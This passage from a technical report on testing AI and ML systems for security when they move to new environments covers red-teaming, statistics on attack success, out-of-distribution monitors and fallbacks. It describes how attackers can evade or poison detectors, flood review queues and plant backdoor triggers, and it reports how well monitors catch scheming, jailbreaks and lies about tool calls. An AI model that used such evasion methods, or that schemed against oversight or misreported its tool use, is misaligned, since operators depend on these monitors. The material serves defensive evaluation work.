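*Combinatorial testing*, one of the techniques that the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) lists for AI systems, makes this more manageable by systematically covering interactions between settings. A common version covers every pair. With seven conditions at three settings each, 18 well-chosen combinations include every pair of settings, which reduces the work to 1,800 attempts. However, at least a third of the three-way combinations remain untested, perhaps including the one that would lead the agent to leak data. Testers should therefore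 add by hand any larger combinations that look risky under their threat model.

### A new threat model and new attacks

Each environment on the list needs its own threat model. In the branch, a forger hands over a card and learns only whether the bank accepts it. The app may respond with a message such as "document not recognised", which helps the forger improve the next version. If the bank puts a copy of the model inside the app to speed up checks, a skilled attacker may be able to extract it and carry out a white-box attack instead of a black-box one.

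The National Academies urge military testers to separate practical attacks from academic ones. They consider attacks that need unrestricted access to a model unlikely to work against a normally protected system. Testers need to reassess this when a system moves to a new environment, which may lack those protections. The National Academies also point out that an attacker can develop an attack on a model that is easier to obtain and then use it against the real target.

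They propose separate red-team exercises for two kinds of adversary. One uses camouflage or deception without attacking the computers, while the other tries to break into the computers before attacking the model. For the bank, the first is a forger with a better printer and the second someone who tampers with the app. A checker that withstands the first may still fail against the second.

Testers can begin by replaying the forgeries that failed in the branch. If some pass on a phone, the move has weakened the checker. If none pass, testers learn much less, because a real forger would design new cards for the phone, perhaps with the flaw placed where glare will hide it. The National Academies found that most research on attacks uses benchmark datasets that are inadequate for simulating attacks in real operation, and that defences built against known attacks do not work against novel ones.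 A fair test therefore needs attackers who know the new environment and the defence and have time to adapt to both.

### The model, its infrastructure and its surroundings

In *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, Smith, Martinez and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, set out a three-part assessment for systems that depend on a machine-learning model. One part covers attacks on the model, such as inputs designed to fool it, tampering with its training data, or repeated queries that reveal how it works. Another covers the infrastructure around the model, including its files, databases and software. The third covers the model's performance in a contested environment, where it may receive inputs unlike those it was trained on.

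The infrastructure is easy to neglect because attacking it may require no knowledge of machine learning. An attacker could replace the saved model, or lower the document checker's threshold in a configuration file so that a poor forgery passes. If the bank copies these files to a rented server when it launches the app, more people may be able to reach them. A test that only submits images will not reveal this wider access.

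To assess performance, testers compare the training and evaluation data with samples from where the system will run, using statistical tests where possible. They also train and evaluate the model independently, in conditions as close as possible to the real ones. Smith and colleagues ask for separate results for groups that matter to the system's purpose or are scarce in the data. For the bank, these would include different countries and document types. A checker that accepts 2% of forgeries overall might accept 20% of forged identity cards from one country, and forgers would eventually discover this weakness.

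The assessment follows the eight steps of a typical red-team exercise:

1. Agree the goal, the scope and the threat model.
2. Recruit a team that includes experts in machine learning and in attacks on it.
3. Gather information from the developers and from public sources.
4. Find the points at which someone could affect the model.
5. Identify weaknesses and plan how to exploit them.
6. Carry out the attacks and the performance tests.
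7. Work out what each result means for the purpose of the whole system.
8. Report the findings and recommend repairs.

The seventh step keeps testers from assuming that every attack that fools the model also defeats the whole system. For example, if a forged passport gets past the checker but the bank then freezes the account, the attack has failed. Smith and colleagues let the team return to any earlier step if this analysis reveals a gap.

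Their method requires more access than many deployers have. Smith and colleagues say testers cannot complete the performance assessment satisfactorily without the training data, the evaluation data and the model's source code. A bank that buys its checker from a software firm may receive none of these, and then it cannot compare phone pictures with the scans used in training. The final report therefore has to state what the team could not assess and what risk this creates. Under the accompanying rubric, a system counts as high-risk if the evaluators cannot obtain its data. Smith and colleagues present the method as a starting point and give no results from using it, so it is more useful for deciding where to look than for estimating how much testers will find.

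### What different kinds of test reveal

Testing on recorded data takes few resources and makes it easy to compare versions of a model, because testers can run the same images through each one. The Department of Defense's manual requires an independent test set that contains both familiar and out-of-distribution examples, shares none with the training data, and stays hidden from developers. If developers knew the test examples, they could tune the model to them, perhaps without meaning to, and a good score would be weak evidence of how the model performs in new conditions. But even a secret set of recordings does not respond to the system's decisions, so it cannot test how the system handles a forger who comes back with a better card after the first is rejected.

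The recordings also have to resemble the new environment. In a 2025 pilot, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The firms tested whole applications, such as a hospital's report summariser and an airport's virtual assistant, mostly with data specific to the application. They rarely used ready-made benchmarks except to look for unsafe content. Few had enough historical data, so several created realistic synthetic examples.

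IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), which draws on the pilot, accepts public benchmarks only if they represent the application's context. It offers none for data leaks, because what an application can leak depends on what it can read. By the same reasoning, earlier leak tests are no longer sufficient once the application gains access to a new database.

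Simulation lets testers create conditions that are too rare or dangerous to wait for. The Department of Defense combines real equipment with simulated surroundings to explore failures safely. In the Singapore pilot, the testing firm Resaro took 100 ordinary queries for an anti-money-laundering assistant and introduced missing values, numerical mistakes and logical errors. Another firm, Guardrails AI, generated a wide range of realistic situations to test the airport's assistant for invented facts, toxic content and needless refusals.

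A simulation contains only what its builders thought to include. If the bank simulates glare by adding white patches to scans, it may miss the way a hologram changes colour under a lamp. The AI Verify Foundation classes its simulation tests as non-adversarial because they cover unusual situations rather than attempts to defeat the system. Testers can make a simulation more relevant to security by letting an attacker choose its conditions, but they still need to check any weakness they find this way with a real card and phone.

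*Red-teaming*, in which people or programs try to make the system fail, can uncover weaknesses that nobody has put into a dataset. One pair in the pilot tried to make a manufacturer's internal assistant disclose confidential designs and its own hidden instructions. The assistant had no outside users, but a malicious employee could have done serious damage. For military systems, the Department of Defense requires live-fire tests to cover evasion, data poisoning, interrogation and extraction. Its manual does not yet apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning, because the department does not consider the test procedures mature enough.

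Red-team results depend heavily on the people involved, and they do not directly give an attack success rate, because five break-ins in a week could come from ten attempts or ten thousand. Khlaaf also criticises AI companies for using the term more narrowly than it was originally meant. In cybersecurity, a red team stages an attack to test whether an organisation can detect and respond to it, whereas someone who probes a chatbot for harmful answers tests only the model. Testers who sent forgeries to the document checker without finding out whether the bank's fraud staff noticed would also be testing only the model.

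A supervised field trial comes closest to real use. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), from the Pentagon's digital and AI office, describes operational testing as representative missions in a realistic environment "against realistic adversaries". An older list in the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023) shows that such an environment may include users, network defenders, administrators, the help desk, training and the other systems that exchange information with the one under test. The help desk would matter to the bank too, since a forger whose card fails might phone and persuade someone to approve it by hand.

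A trial with only honest customers does not test security. If one application in a thousand involves a forged document, 5,000 applications will include only about five forgeries, and the bank may not recognise the ones that succeed. The bank has to invite testers to submit specimen forgeries under legal supervision. Staff who watch every application during the trial can make the results misleading, because they act as a safeguard that will disappear afterwards. So at least some of the attacks should go through the process exactly as it will run after the trial, and the bank should cancel any resulting account.

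When an attack succeeds, the final result may not show which part failed. IMDA distinguishes *output testing*, which tests the application as a whole, from *component testing*, which tests its parts. For example, an output test might show that a forged card opened an account, while component tests would show whether the model accepted the card, the app failed to detect a stored image, or a reviewer overruled a correct warning.

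The Singapore pilot is evidence of how organisations test their systems, but not of how secure those systems were. Its organisers did not ask to see the test results. Most deployers were concerned with inaccuracy, breaches of regulations and unsafe content, and security was a lower priority. Humans checked the output in 12 of the 17 applications, so the pilot offers limited evidence about systems that act alone.

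### Measuring the loss of security

*Degradation* is the change in attack success rate between the designed environment and the new one. Testers can express it as a difference or as a ratio:

difference = attack success rate in the new environment − attack success rate in the designed environment

ratio = attack success rate in the new environment ÷ attack success rate in the designed environment

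Suppose the document checker accepts 2% of forged documents in branches and 10% on phones, counting only the model's verdict. The difference is 8 percentage points, or eight more successes in every hundred attempts. The ratio is 5, so each attempt is five times as likely to succeed. Testers should report both. A rise from 0.1% to 1% is only 0.9 points but a tenfold increase, while a rise from 40% to 50% is 10 points but a ratio of only 1.25. If no attack succeeded in the designed environment, the ratio is undefined.

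Small tests leave both measures uncertain. If testers submit 100 forgeries in each environment and see 2 and 10 successes, a standard 95% interval runs from about 1.1 to 22 for the ratio and from about 1.5 to 14.5 percentage points for the difference. The bank could be fairly sure from this test that phones were worse, but not whether the problem was minor or severe. With 1,000 forgeries in each environment and the same success rates, the interval for the ratio narrows to about 3 to 8.

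Testers also need to record how the system treats honest users, because a checker that rejects every document has an attack success rate of zero. The Department of Defense's guidebook gives an example in which the makers of a chemical-weapon detector earn a bonus for catching attacks, and so tend to produce one that raises too many false alarms to be usable. In the Singapore pilot, testers of the airport's assistant measured how often it refused requests it should have answered.

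### The average and the worst environment

The 10% rate on phones could be an average over very different conditions. Suppose testers submit equal numbers of forgeries in five conditions, and the checker accepts 3% in daylight, 4% in indoor light, 5% in dim light, 8% with blur and 30% with glare. The average is 10%, but a forger who discovers the problem with glare will use a lamp every time. That forger's acceptance rate is 15 times the branch rate, not 5 times, and ten independent attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success.

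Weighting the conditions by how often customers encounter them makes the average look even better, because most customers avoid glare. That average helps predict complaints, but the worst condition an attacker can choose matters more for security, and the report should state it separately.

The worst result is the most likely to be partly due to chance. If testers try 50 forgeries in each of 20 conditions, and the true success rate is 2% in all of them, there is about an 80% chance that at least one condition will show a rate of 6% or more. Testers should repeat the test with new forgeries in the worst-performing condition before the bank redesigns its app around it.

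### Equal effort on both sides

Differences in attackers' effort or experience can easily distort a comparison between environments. Suppose testers obtained the 2% rate in branches with a set of old forgeries but spent a month designing cards for the phone test. If the same month of work would have raised the branch rate to 6%, the phone rate is really about 1.7 times the branch rate, not 5 times. Conversely, a team that has studied the branch system for years but spends one afternoon on the app will make the app look safer than it is.

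Equal effort means similar skill, time, money and information, not identical attacks. The same effort can allow far more attempts in one environment than in another. In a week, a forger might visit five branches but send thousands of pictures through the app. Testers can therefore make two comparisons. To isolate the strength of the detector, they can give attackers the same number of attempts in both environments. To measure what a real attacker gains by switching environments, they can give attackers a week in each and allow as many attempts as the environment permits.

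### Separating the detector from the number of attempts

The second comparison can look far worse than the first. If a forger makes ten independent attempts and needs only one to succeed, the chance of success is about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰) at the detector's branch detection rate and about 65% (1 − 0.90¹⁰) at its phone detection rate.

| Chance of at least one success | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
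| Detector accepts 2% of forgeries, as in the branch | 2% | 18% |
| Detector accepts 10% of forgeries, as on phones | 10% | 65% |

A forger's chance of success rises from 2% with one attempt in the branch to 65% with ten attempts on the phone, an increase of 63 points. The weaker detector alone would add 8 points, and the extra attempts alone would add 16. The other 39 points appear only when both changes happen together, so there is no single correct way to divide the increase between them.

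The table is more useful for choosing a repair. If the bank retrained the detector to match its branch performance but still allowed ten attempts, a forger would have an 18% chance of being accepted, nine times the original 2%. If it kept the current detector and allowed one attempt, the chance would be 10%. Honest customers often need a second try, so the bank might allow three attempts, which would give a forger a 27% chance with the current detector and about 6% with a retrained one. These figures assume that the bank can enforce the limit. A forger who can start again with another phone number can avoid it, and with unlimited attempts even the retrained detector will eventually accept a forgery.

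The ratio between attackers' success rates against the two detectors also shrinks as attempts increase. It is 5 for one attempt, about 3.6 for ten and about 1.6 for fifty, because the chance of success cannot exceed 100%. If a test allows many attempts and the report gives only the final success rate, a much weaker detector can look almost as good as a strong one, so the report has to give the number of attempts beside the result.

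The 65% figure assumes that attempts are independent, which is seldom true in practice. If one forger in ten has a card that always passes and the others have cards that never do, a forger's average chance of getting through in ten attempts is still 10%. The bank can measure this chance directly by giving each tester ten attempts, allowing changes between them, and counting how many testers succeed at least once.

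### When no attack succeeds

Suppose testers repair the checker, submit 100 forgeries on phones and see every one rejected. If the true success rate is r and the attempts are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − r)¹⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when r is about 3%, so 3% is the 95% upper limit on the success rate. A convenient approximation for larger tests is 3 divided by the number of attempts. (The 2.6% limit given earlier for Saban's 140 failed attacks on browser agents comes from a stricter, two-sided calculation, which would give 3.6% here.)

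A limit of 3% may not be reassuring, because a forger with ten independent attempts at that rate would succeed at least once about 26% of the time. To show with the same confidence that the checker is no worse than the original 2%, testers would need 149 forgery attempts that all fail, and to show that fewer than one forgery in a thousand passes, they would need about 3,000.

The attempts must also be independent. If the 100 submissions are photographs of five forged cards taken from slightly different angles, the test may provide little more information than five attempts would. The upper limit for five failed attempts is about 45%.

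Even with 100 independent attempts, the limit applies only to the kinds of attack the testers sampled. It does not cover an adaptive attacker, who may invent a method outside the sample. More attempts with the same methods make the estimate for those methods more precise but do not extend the limit to new ones.

Testers can simulate an adaptive attacker more closely by treating a whole campaign as one trial. They might give a team a week, access to the app and freedom to change its methods, then record only whether it succeeded. If twenty independent teams all failed, the 95% upper confidence limit on a similar team's chance of success would still be about 14%. That limit would not apply to a criminal group with better forgers or a year to spend.

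### Environments that nobody listed

Testers cannot list every way that real conditions might differ from those a system was built for. A bank that tests phones in glare and dim light may not think of customers who photograph a passport displayed on another screen. Some threats cannot be fully listed even in principle. In a *backdoor attack*, an attacker tampers with the training data so that the model misbehaves only when it sees a secret trigger, such as a particular mark on a card. The National Academies consider it infeasible to test every possible trigger. Testing in unfamiliar environments could therefore give false comfort, because the dangerous environment may be one that nobody tested.

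Tests do not have to cover every environment if their results limit where people may use the system. The National Academies compare this to stress-testing hardware. Testers push the system beyond its original conditions, find out where it stops working, and tell operators the limits. Khlaaf makes a similar point about aircraft. Regulators approve one design at a time against specific requirements, without asking for proof that every conceivable vehicle would be safe. Showing that a driving system works on a motorway in clear weather does not justify using it on city streets, even if no test has shown that it fails there.

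For the document checker, the bank could permit phone checks only for the document types it tested, and only with a live picture and no more than three attempts. It could send everything else to a clerk. A new type of passport would then go to the clerk by default, so the bank would not have to predict it. A gap in the tests would take up some staff time instead of letting in forgeries.

This answers much of the objection for a system with a narrow job. It is less convincing for a general-purpose assistant. Customers pay for such an assistant largely because it can handle requests its developer did not foresee, so the developer has a strong incentive to set loose limits. Limits also do not help against a new attack inside the permitted environment, such as a backdoor trigger on an approved type of passport. They work only if the bank can tell when a submission falls outside them, and a forger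 with a stored image will try to make it look like a live picture.

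## Detecting that a system has left its environment, and what it should do next

A bank that permits phone checks only for tested documents and conditions still has to notice when a submission falls outside them. A single picture may be unlike anything in the tests, or thousands of pictures may each differ slightly from the tested ones. Someone may also change the configuration, such as by adding a tool, a network connection or a new group of users, while the pictures stay the same. An operator has to monitor for each of these changes separately, because a monitor built for one can easily miss the others.

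### Odd inputs, slow drift and changed settings

Suppose the bank measures the sharpness of every scan, and familiar scans average 100 with a standard deviation of 10. A blurred photograph that scores 40 stands out by itself. If the scanners age and the average falls to 95, no single scan looks odd, since 95 is an ordinary score. But the average of 100 scans normally varies by only about 1 point, so a 5-point drop is easy to see in a batch of that size.

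*Drift* is the usual name for such changes over time. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) separates abrupt, gradual and recurring drift, and describes abrupt drift as the easiest to detect. Its methods compare incoming data with old data without needing to measure the model's performance, which helps when correct labels are scarce. However, a monitor that checks only inputs cannot detect drift that leaves the inputs looking normal. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending Transcend*, give the example of a new malware family whose recorded features are the same as those of harmless apps.

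Monitoring based on inputs can also miss configuration changes. When a company lets its email assistant send replies, a planted instruction can now leak data, but the incoming messages are like those from before the change, so any score based on them stays level. When someone opens a Ray cluster to the internet, the owner's jobs don't change either, and the first unusual input may be the attack.

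The operator therefore has to monitor the configuration directly. It can keep a record of the approved model version, instructions, thresholds, tools, permissions, network access and user groups, and have software compare the running system with that record. If they differ, the software should block the change, or at least raise an alarm, until someone has repeated the affected security tests. The deployer's list of protections from before the move is a good starting point for the record.

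Such a record covers only what the operator can see. A supplier may update a hosted model without changing its name, or clerks may share a login with temporary staff. Occasional test attacks can reveal these changes, which comparing settings would miss.

The line between data and configuration is less clear for agents, because many save notes from earlier tasks and retrieve them later. A saved note can change what an agent does even when its tools and the user's request stay the same. *DriftGuard* (2026) estimates the risk of each retrieved memory before every action and neutralises any above a threshold. Its training examples came from changing one memory at a time and recording the effect. *GAF-Guard* (2025) uses a language model to rate how well a message fits the application's context. This could catch a request for malware sent to a banking assistant, but ordinary banking questions from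 a stranger would get a good rating.

### Score, threshold, decision

An out-of-distribution detector works in three steps. It computes a score for how unusual an input is, compares the score with a threshold that its developers set on known data, and accepts or rejects the input. One common score is the *Mahalanobis distance*. Write h for the list of numbers that a neural network computes from an input, μ for the average of those lists over familiar inputs, and Σ for the matrix that describes how the numbers vary, separately and together. Then

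score = √[ (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) ]

With a single number such as sharpness, the score is the distance from the average in standard deviations. A scan with a sharpness of 75 scores 2.5. With several numbers, the matrix also raises the score for unusual combinations. An image that is both very bright and very sharp may score high even if each value is common.

Suppose phone pictures have an average sharpness of 70 with the same standard deviation of 10, and both groups follow a normal distribution. The threshold then has these effects:

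| Threshold | Familiar scans rejected | Phone pictures missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 13% | 7% |
| 2.0 | 5% | 16% |
| 2.6 | 0.9% | 34% |
| 3.0 | 0.3% | 50% |

Developers can measure the false alarm rate (middle column) before launch because they have familiar scans to test on. They usually can't measure how many unfamiliar inputs the detector misses (last column), because they haven't seen those inputs yet. A detector sold with "1% false alarms" may therefore miss a third of unfamiliar inputs or nearly all of them.

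### Detection for language models

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such detectors help guardrails catch failures they were never trained on. Existing guardrails were trained on so much safety data that outsiders can hardly find anything new to them, so the researchers trained their own on about 85,000 conversations, deliberately leaving out seven kinds of failure. They set each threshold so that 1% of familiar, safe conversations raised an alarm.

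Two detectors were added to the guardrail, one using the Mahalanobis distance and the other using *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model trained on safe conversations predicts the text.

| Type of conversation | Flagged by guardrail alone | Flagged with both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46% | 70% |
| Scheming against oversight | 37% | 51% |
| Extreme flattery | 50% | 60% |
| Attempts to control the user | 83% | 90% |
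| Lies about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 0.6% |
| Harmless conversations in Swahili | 0% | 98% |

The average across the seven kinds of failure rises from 31% to 39%. (The published averages, 39% and 46%, also include a set of familiar harmful conversations.) The gain on jailbreaks is large enough to matter for security. The results for tools and code are worrying, because an agent could do the most damage through those failures. Feng and colleagues explain that a lie about a tool may involve only a few unusual words, which barely change the average perplexity of a long conversation.

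The false alarms on Swahili come from treating unfamiliar input as suspicious. A company that launched its assistant in Kenya with both detectors would have blocked nearly every customer who wrote in Swahili. When Feng and colleagues gave the Mahalanobis detector just 20 harmless Swahili conversations as familiar examples, its false alarm rate on the language fell from 98% to 8%, and its detection of the other failures stayed about the same. However, the benchmark has no harmful Swahili conversations, so nobody knows how many of those the detector would now accept as familiar.

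### Conformal rejection of malware verdicts

A malware detector can also decline to give a verdict when an app is unlike the examples behind it. Barbero and colleagues built Transcendent for this purpose, as a successor to a 2017 system called Transcend. It leaves the underlying classifier alone and judges each of its predictions:

1. The classifier predicts a class, say "harmless".
2. Transcendent computes a *nonconformity score*, α*, for how poorly the app fits that class. For a linear classifier such as Drebin, the score can simply be higher the closer the app lies to the boundary between the classes.
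3. It compares α* with the scores of calibration examples, older apps with known labels that it holds back for this comparison. The result is a p-value:

   p = calibration examples of the predicted class with a score of at least α* ÷ all calibration examples of that class

4. If p is below the threshold for the class, it rejects the prediction and sends the app to quarantine.

If 30 of 1,000 harmless calibration apps fit the harmless class at least as poorly as the new app does, the new app's p-value is 0.03. That is below a threshold of 0.05, so an analyst would have to look at the app.

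Transcendent takes its p-values from *conformal prediction*, which can guarantee how often its answers are right, but only if old and new examples effectively come from the same source. Drift breaks that condition, so the guarantee no longer holds. Transcendent instead uses a low p-value as a sign that the condition has failed.

Barbero and colleagues followed the test rules from *TESSERACT*, training Drebin on Android apps from 2014 and testing it on those from the next 48 months. They chose thresholds that gave the best F1 score on accepted predictions while rejecting less than 15% of the calibration data. The table gives the area under time for F1, which also comes from *TESSERACT*.

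| Version of Transcendent | No rejection | Accepted predictions | Rejected predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One calibration set | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Ten calibration sets and a majority vote | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.06 |

When they set thresholds on the classifier's own probabilities instead, the version with ten sets reached only 0.53. The F1 of zero for rejected predictions shows only that Drebin would have caught none of the malware in quarantine, because F1 ignores harmless apps that a classifier correctly passes. Barbero and colleagues take the zero to mean that every rejected app would have been an error, but some of the rejected harmless apps may have needed no review.

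A newer test found much smaller gains. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) compared 16 ways of scoring doubtful predictions on about 225,000 Android apps from 2021 to 2024. Each detector received 400 new labels a month for retraining and had a target of referring 400 apps a month to analysts. Cavallaro also worked on Transcendent, so this is not a fully independent check.

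All four versions of Transcendent raised F1 on accepted predictions by 6 to 7 points. The best went from 38% to 45%, which is still poor. Rejection lowered nine of the other twelve F1 scores. This can happen when a detector's correct malware alarms are mostly borderline cases, because rejecting doubtful predictions then removes more correct alarms than errors. The analysts may still catch the rejected malware, so a lower F1 on accepted apps does not necessarily mean that the whole process is less secure.

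The comparison with the older result is not exact. Herzog and colleagues set thresholds from recent scores without labels, because a company would rarely have enough labels to search for the best thresholds as Barbero and colleagues did. More generally, they found that the 400 apps each score ranked as most doubtful, which an analyst would check first, contained only 17% to 31% of a month's errors, compared with 12% for a random choice.

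Some detectors had their highest error rates where their scores indicated the most confidence. With one score, based on distance from the centre of each class, the 1% of apps that looked most typical had an error rate of 17%, about twice the usual rate. The analysts' workload was also hard to predict. One score referred 24% of incoming apps to them, when the target was 12%.

*DRMD* trains its classifier to reject apps, with an explicit penalty for doing so. It can withhold a verdict as soon as an app arrives, whereas earlier systems waited until the end of the month. In the comparison by Herzog and colleagues, it was the best detector overall, with an F1 of 43.5%, but rejection improved that by only 0.1 points.

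### CorrectGuard: checking verdicts that nobody may read

An operator normally checks whether a guardrail still works by reading some of its decisions and labelling the errors. Privacy rules or contracts may forbid this. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) describe a way for a separate model to estimate whether each decision is right. All three work at Microsoft, whose customers can restrict human access to their messages.

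If x is the message, ŷ the guardrail's decision and y the correct decision, the separate model estimates

c(x, ŷ) = P(y = ŷ | x, ŷ)

The developers run public messages with known labels through the guardrail, record which of its decisions were right, and train or prompt the separate model with the results. This requires no access to the guardrail's internals or to labelled customer messages.

Faulkner and colleagues used about 46,500 texts from 13 datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections, attempts to extract information and harmless messages. They built the checker from twelve datasets at a time and held out the thirteenth to imitate new traffic. They used three open guardrails as substitutes for closed commercial ones. A checker that accepted every decision would be right exactly as often as the guardrail, so a useful checker must score higher than the guardrail's accuracy,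 shown in the first column of figures.

| Guardrail | Guardrail's own accuracy | Best checker using GPT-5.4 | Best fine-tuned checker | Checker using fingerprints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1-2B | 58% | 84% | 73% | 59% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 68% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 69% | 83% | 76% | 72% |

The GPT-5.4 checkers received ten labelled examples in their prompt. The fingerprints are used when not even a machine is allowed to read the message. To make one, software removes personal details, converts the text into 3,072 numbers, keeps only the sign of each number, and adds noise. This protects privacy but leaves the checker little information to use.

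Part of the gain from using GPT-5.4 as a checker may come from its being a better judge of harmful messages than the small guardrail models it was checking. A guardrail's decision has only two possible values, so if a checker correctly calls it wrong, the opposite decision must be right. A checker that is 84% accurate could therefore replace the guardrail and classify messages with the same accuracy. The largest gain was with the weakest guardrail, which is consistent with this explanation.

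An operator could accept the decisions that the checker rates as reliable and send the rest to a stronger system. If the operator tolerated errors in 15% of accepted decisions, the best checker that produces a numerical score would let it accept 38% to 52% of all decisions, depending on the guardrail. With a 10% tolerance, it could accept 24% to 36%. So even in a good case, about half of the decisions would need another check.

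The scores are much better for ranking decisions than for estimating how many are wrong. Even the best-calibrated checker's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 21 points on average. Faulkner and colleagues therefore warn against reading the scores as estimates of a guardrail's accuracy in use, and recommend choosing thresholds from tested results. But an operator that cannot label customer messages cannot run that test on its own traffic, and results varied widely between datasets. For Qwen3Guard, the most accurate checker helped on only 6 of the 13 datasets. The study also used public datasets instead of real customer traffic and did not test attempts to mislead the checker. A message that fools a guardrail might also contain an instruction for the checker.

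### When the detector is the target

An adaptive attacker who knows about a detector can design inputs that it wrongly classifies as familiar. *Better the Devil you Know* (2019) tested this on image classifiers. Its detectors, including the widely used ODIN, flagged a picture as unfamiliar when the classifier's confidence was low, so attackers could alter an unrelated picture until the classifier was confident about it. Up to 47.5% of the altered pictures got past one type of detector, and ODIN's detection rate also fell drastically.

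*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) attacked familiar pictures, unfamiliar pictures and both together, and found that some detection methods failed completely. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) likewise describes detectors as vulnerable unless developers train them against attacks. These results come from image research and are several years old, but the newer tests on language models and malware provide little evidence about this danger because none included an attacker trying to beat the detector.

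An attacker can sometimes fool a classifier without having to defeat the detector that screens for unfamiliar inputs. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) changed each colour value in familiar pictures by at most 1 step in 255 to fool a classifier. The detectors accepted most of the altered pictures as familiar, which is reasonable because they barely differed from ordinary ones. Such a detector therefore can't replace a classifier that resists attack.

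An attacker could also manipulate a monitor that keeps updating its baseline for normal inputs. In the label-free method of Herzog and colleagues, each month's threshold is set at the level that would have sent an average of 400 apps a month for review over the previous six months. An attacker could submit 400 very unusual but harmless apps every month. After six months, these apps alone would account for the average of 400, so the threshold would rise to their level and moderately unusual malware would pass without review. Herzog and colleagues did not test this attack. An operator can make it harder by leaving suspicious submissions out of the calibration data.

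Attackers can also cause false alarms. *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (2024) includes attacks that make familiar images look unfamiliar to the detector. Such attacks are useful to anyone who gains from the system's response to an alarm.

### Comparing the fallbacks

A fallback is what a system does when it can no longer be relied on. Each fallback gives up something different, and an attacker may want to cause that loss.

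| Fallback | What it protects | How it can fail | Why an attacker might trigger it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the input | Stops a doubtful request from going further | Blocks honest users whose inputs are unusual | To shut out a group of customers |
| Reduce permissions | Limits the damage while some work continues | Leaves the permission that the attack needs | To stop a security agent from isolating infected machines |
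| Hand over to a person | Adds judgement and outside information | Reviewers may be slow, tired or unable to see the problem | To fill the queue |
| Switch to a simpler system | Keeps a basic service running | The simpler system may be easier to fool | To face the weaker defence |
| Stop | Prevents any further harmful output | Ends the useful service too | To cause an outage |

Having people review the inputs a system rejects is often the most attractive choice, but their time is limited. Barbero and colleagues' system rejected about 26 apps a day on average, and an average company can label an estimated 80. An attacker could use up the remaining capacity by adding 54 apps a day that are strange enough to be rejected.

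Suppose the bank's reviewers can handle 200 doubtful pictures a day, and honest customers produce 100. Someone then sends 1,900 pictures of random objects. If the reviewers pick cases at random, they reach only about 10 of the 100 honest ones. The bank could refuse every case they don't reach, which would turn away about 90 honest customers. It could also accept those cases automatically, but then a forger whose picture was among them would get an account without review. Refusal or delay is clearly the safer default for opening accounts, but for a hospital's alarm system, silence could be more dangerous than a false alarm.

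The bank can make flooding harder by limiting how many places in the queue one device or account may take, and by reviewing existing customers separately. A graded response also helps. In Barbero and colleagues' example, a website that suspects some accounts are fake asks the owners of doubtful ones to solve a simple puzzle at their next login, and demands proof of identity only where the classifier's verdict is reliable. Honest people pass the puzzle quickly, and the website doesn't need someone to review each case. But the puzzle is a weak barrier against a determined attacker, so it suits cases where a mistake does little harm.

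Reducing permissions works best when the operator knows which connection makes an attack dangerous. If an email assistant receives an unfamiliar type of message, the company can let it summarise the message but require an employee to approve anything it sends. This is somewhat less convenient for the employee, but it prevents an attacker from using the assistant to send out stolen data. Removing the assistant's calendar access instead would be just as inconvenient, and the assistant could still send the data.

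The right response also depends on what has changed. If one picture is odd, the bank can reject it or send it to a clerk without affecting anyone else. If the whole stream of pictures drifts, handling each one separately may overwhelm the clerks, and the bank should label a sample, repeat its security tests and perhaps narrow the permitted uses. Barbero and colleagues recommend treating a rising rejection rate as a sign that the model needs retraining or other repair. If someone has added an unapproved tool or opened a network port, the bank should undo the change, because rejecting individual pictures would leave the tool or port in place.

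A fallback, whether a simpler system or a human reviewer, also works only under certain conditions. The bank may plan to send customers back to its branches if the app fails, but by then it may have closed half of them, and the remaining clerks may not have inspected a passport for two years. The bank therefore needs to test the fallback with forged documents and a realistic number of customers, just as it tests the app.

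## What assessment checklists ask

After testing a system and preparing a fallback, an organisation often has to explain this work to a manager, a customer or an auditor. Assessment checklists contain questions about how the organisation designed, tested and runs the system. Specific questions are more useful, because a bank that has tested forged passports only in its branches can answer "yes" to a vague question without noticing that nobody has tried one on a phone. Most of these checklists are for self-assessment, so the people who answer the questions usually also decide whether the answers are good enough.

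### The 2019 question and its successors

In June 2018 the European Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI, with 52 members from universities, companies and civil society. The group's ethics guidelines of April 2019 included a pilot checklist. *Considerations in assessing trustworthy AI* reproduces the checklist's five questions on "Resilience to attack and security", including "Did you verify how your system behaves in unexpected situations and environments?"

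By placing this question under security, the group treated a new environment as something attackers might use, as well as a threat to accuracy. But the wording is loose, and an unexpected situation could be a power cut or a forger with a lamp. A developer who had watched the system fail in both could truthfully answer "yes", because that answer requires only that someone checked the behaviour, even if it was unacceptable.

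The group tested the pilot list in the second half of 2019, using questionnaires, fifty interviews with companies and an online forum. In July 2020 it published the final version, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self assessment*, which no longer contains the question about unexpected environments.

| Security question in the 2019 pilot | Closest match in ALTAI |
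|---|---|
| Did you assess which attacks could succeed? | Almost the same question |
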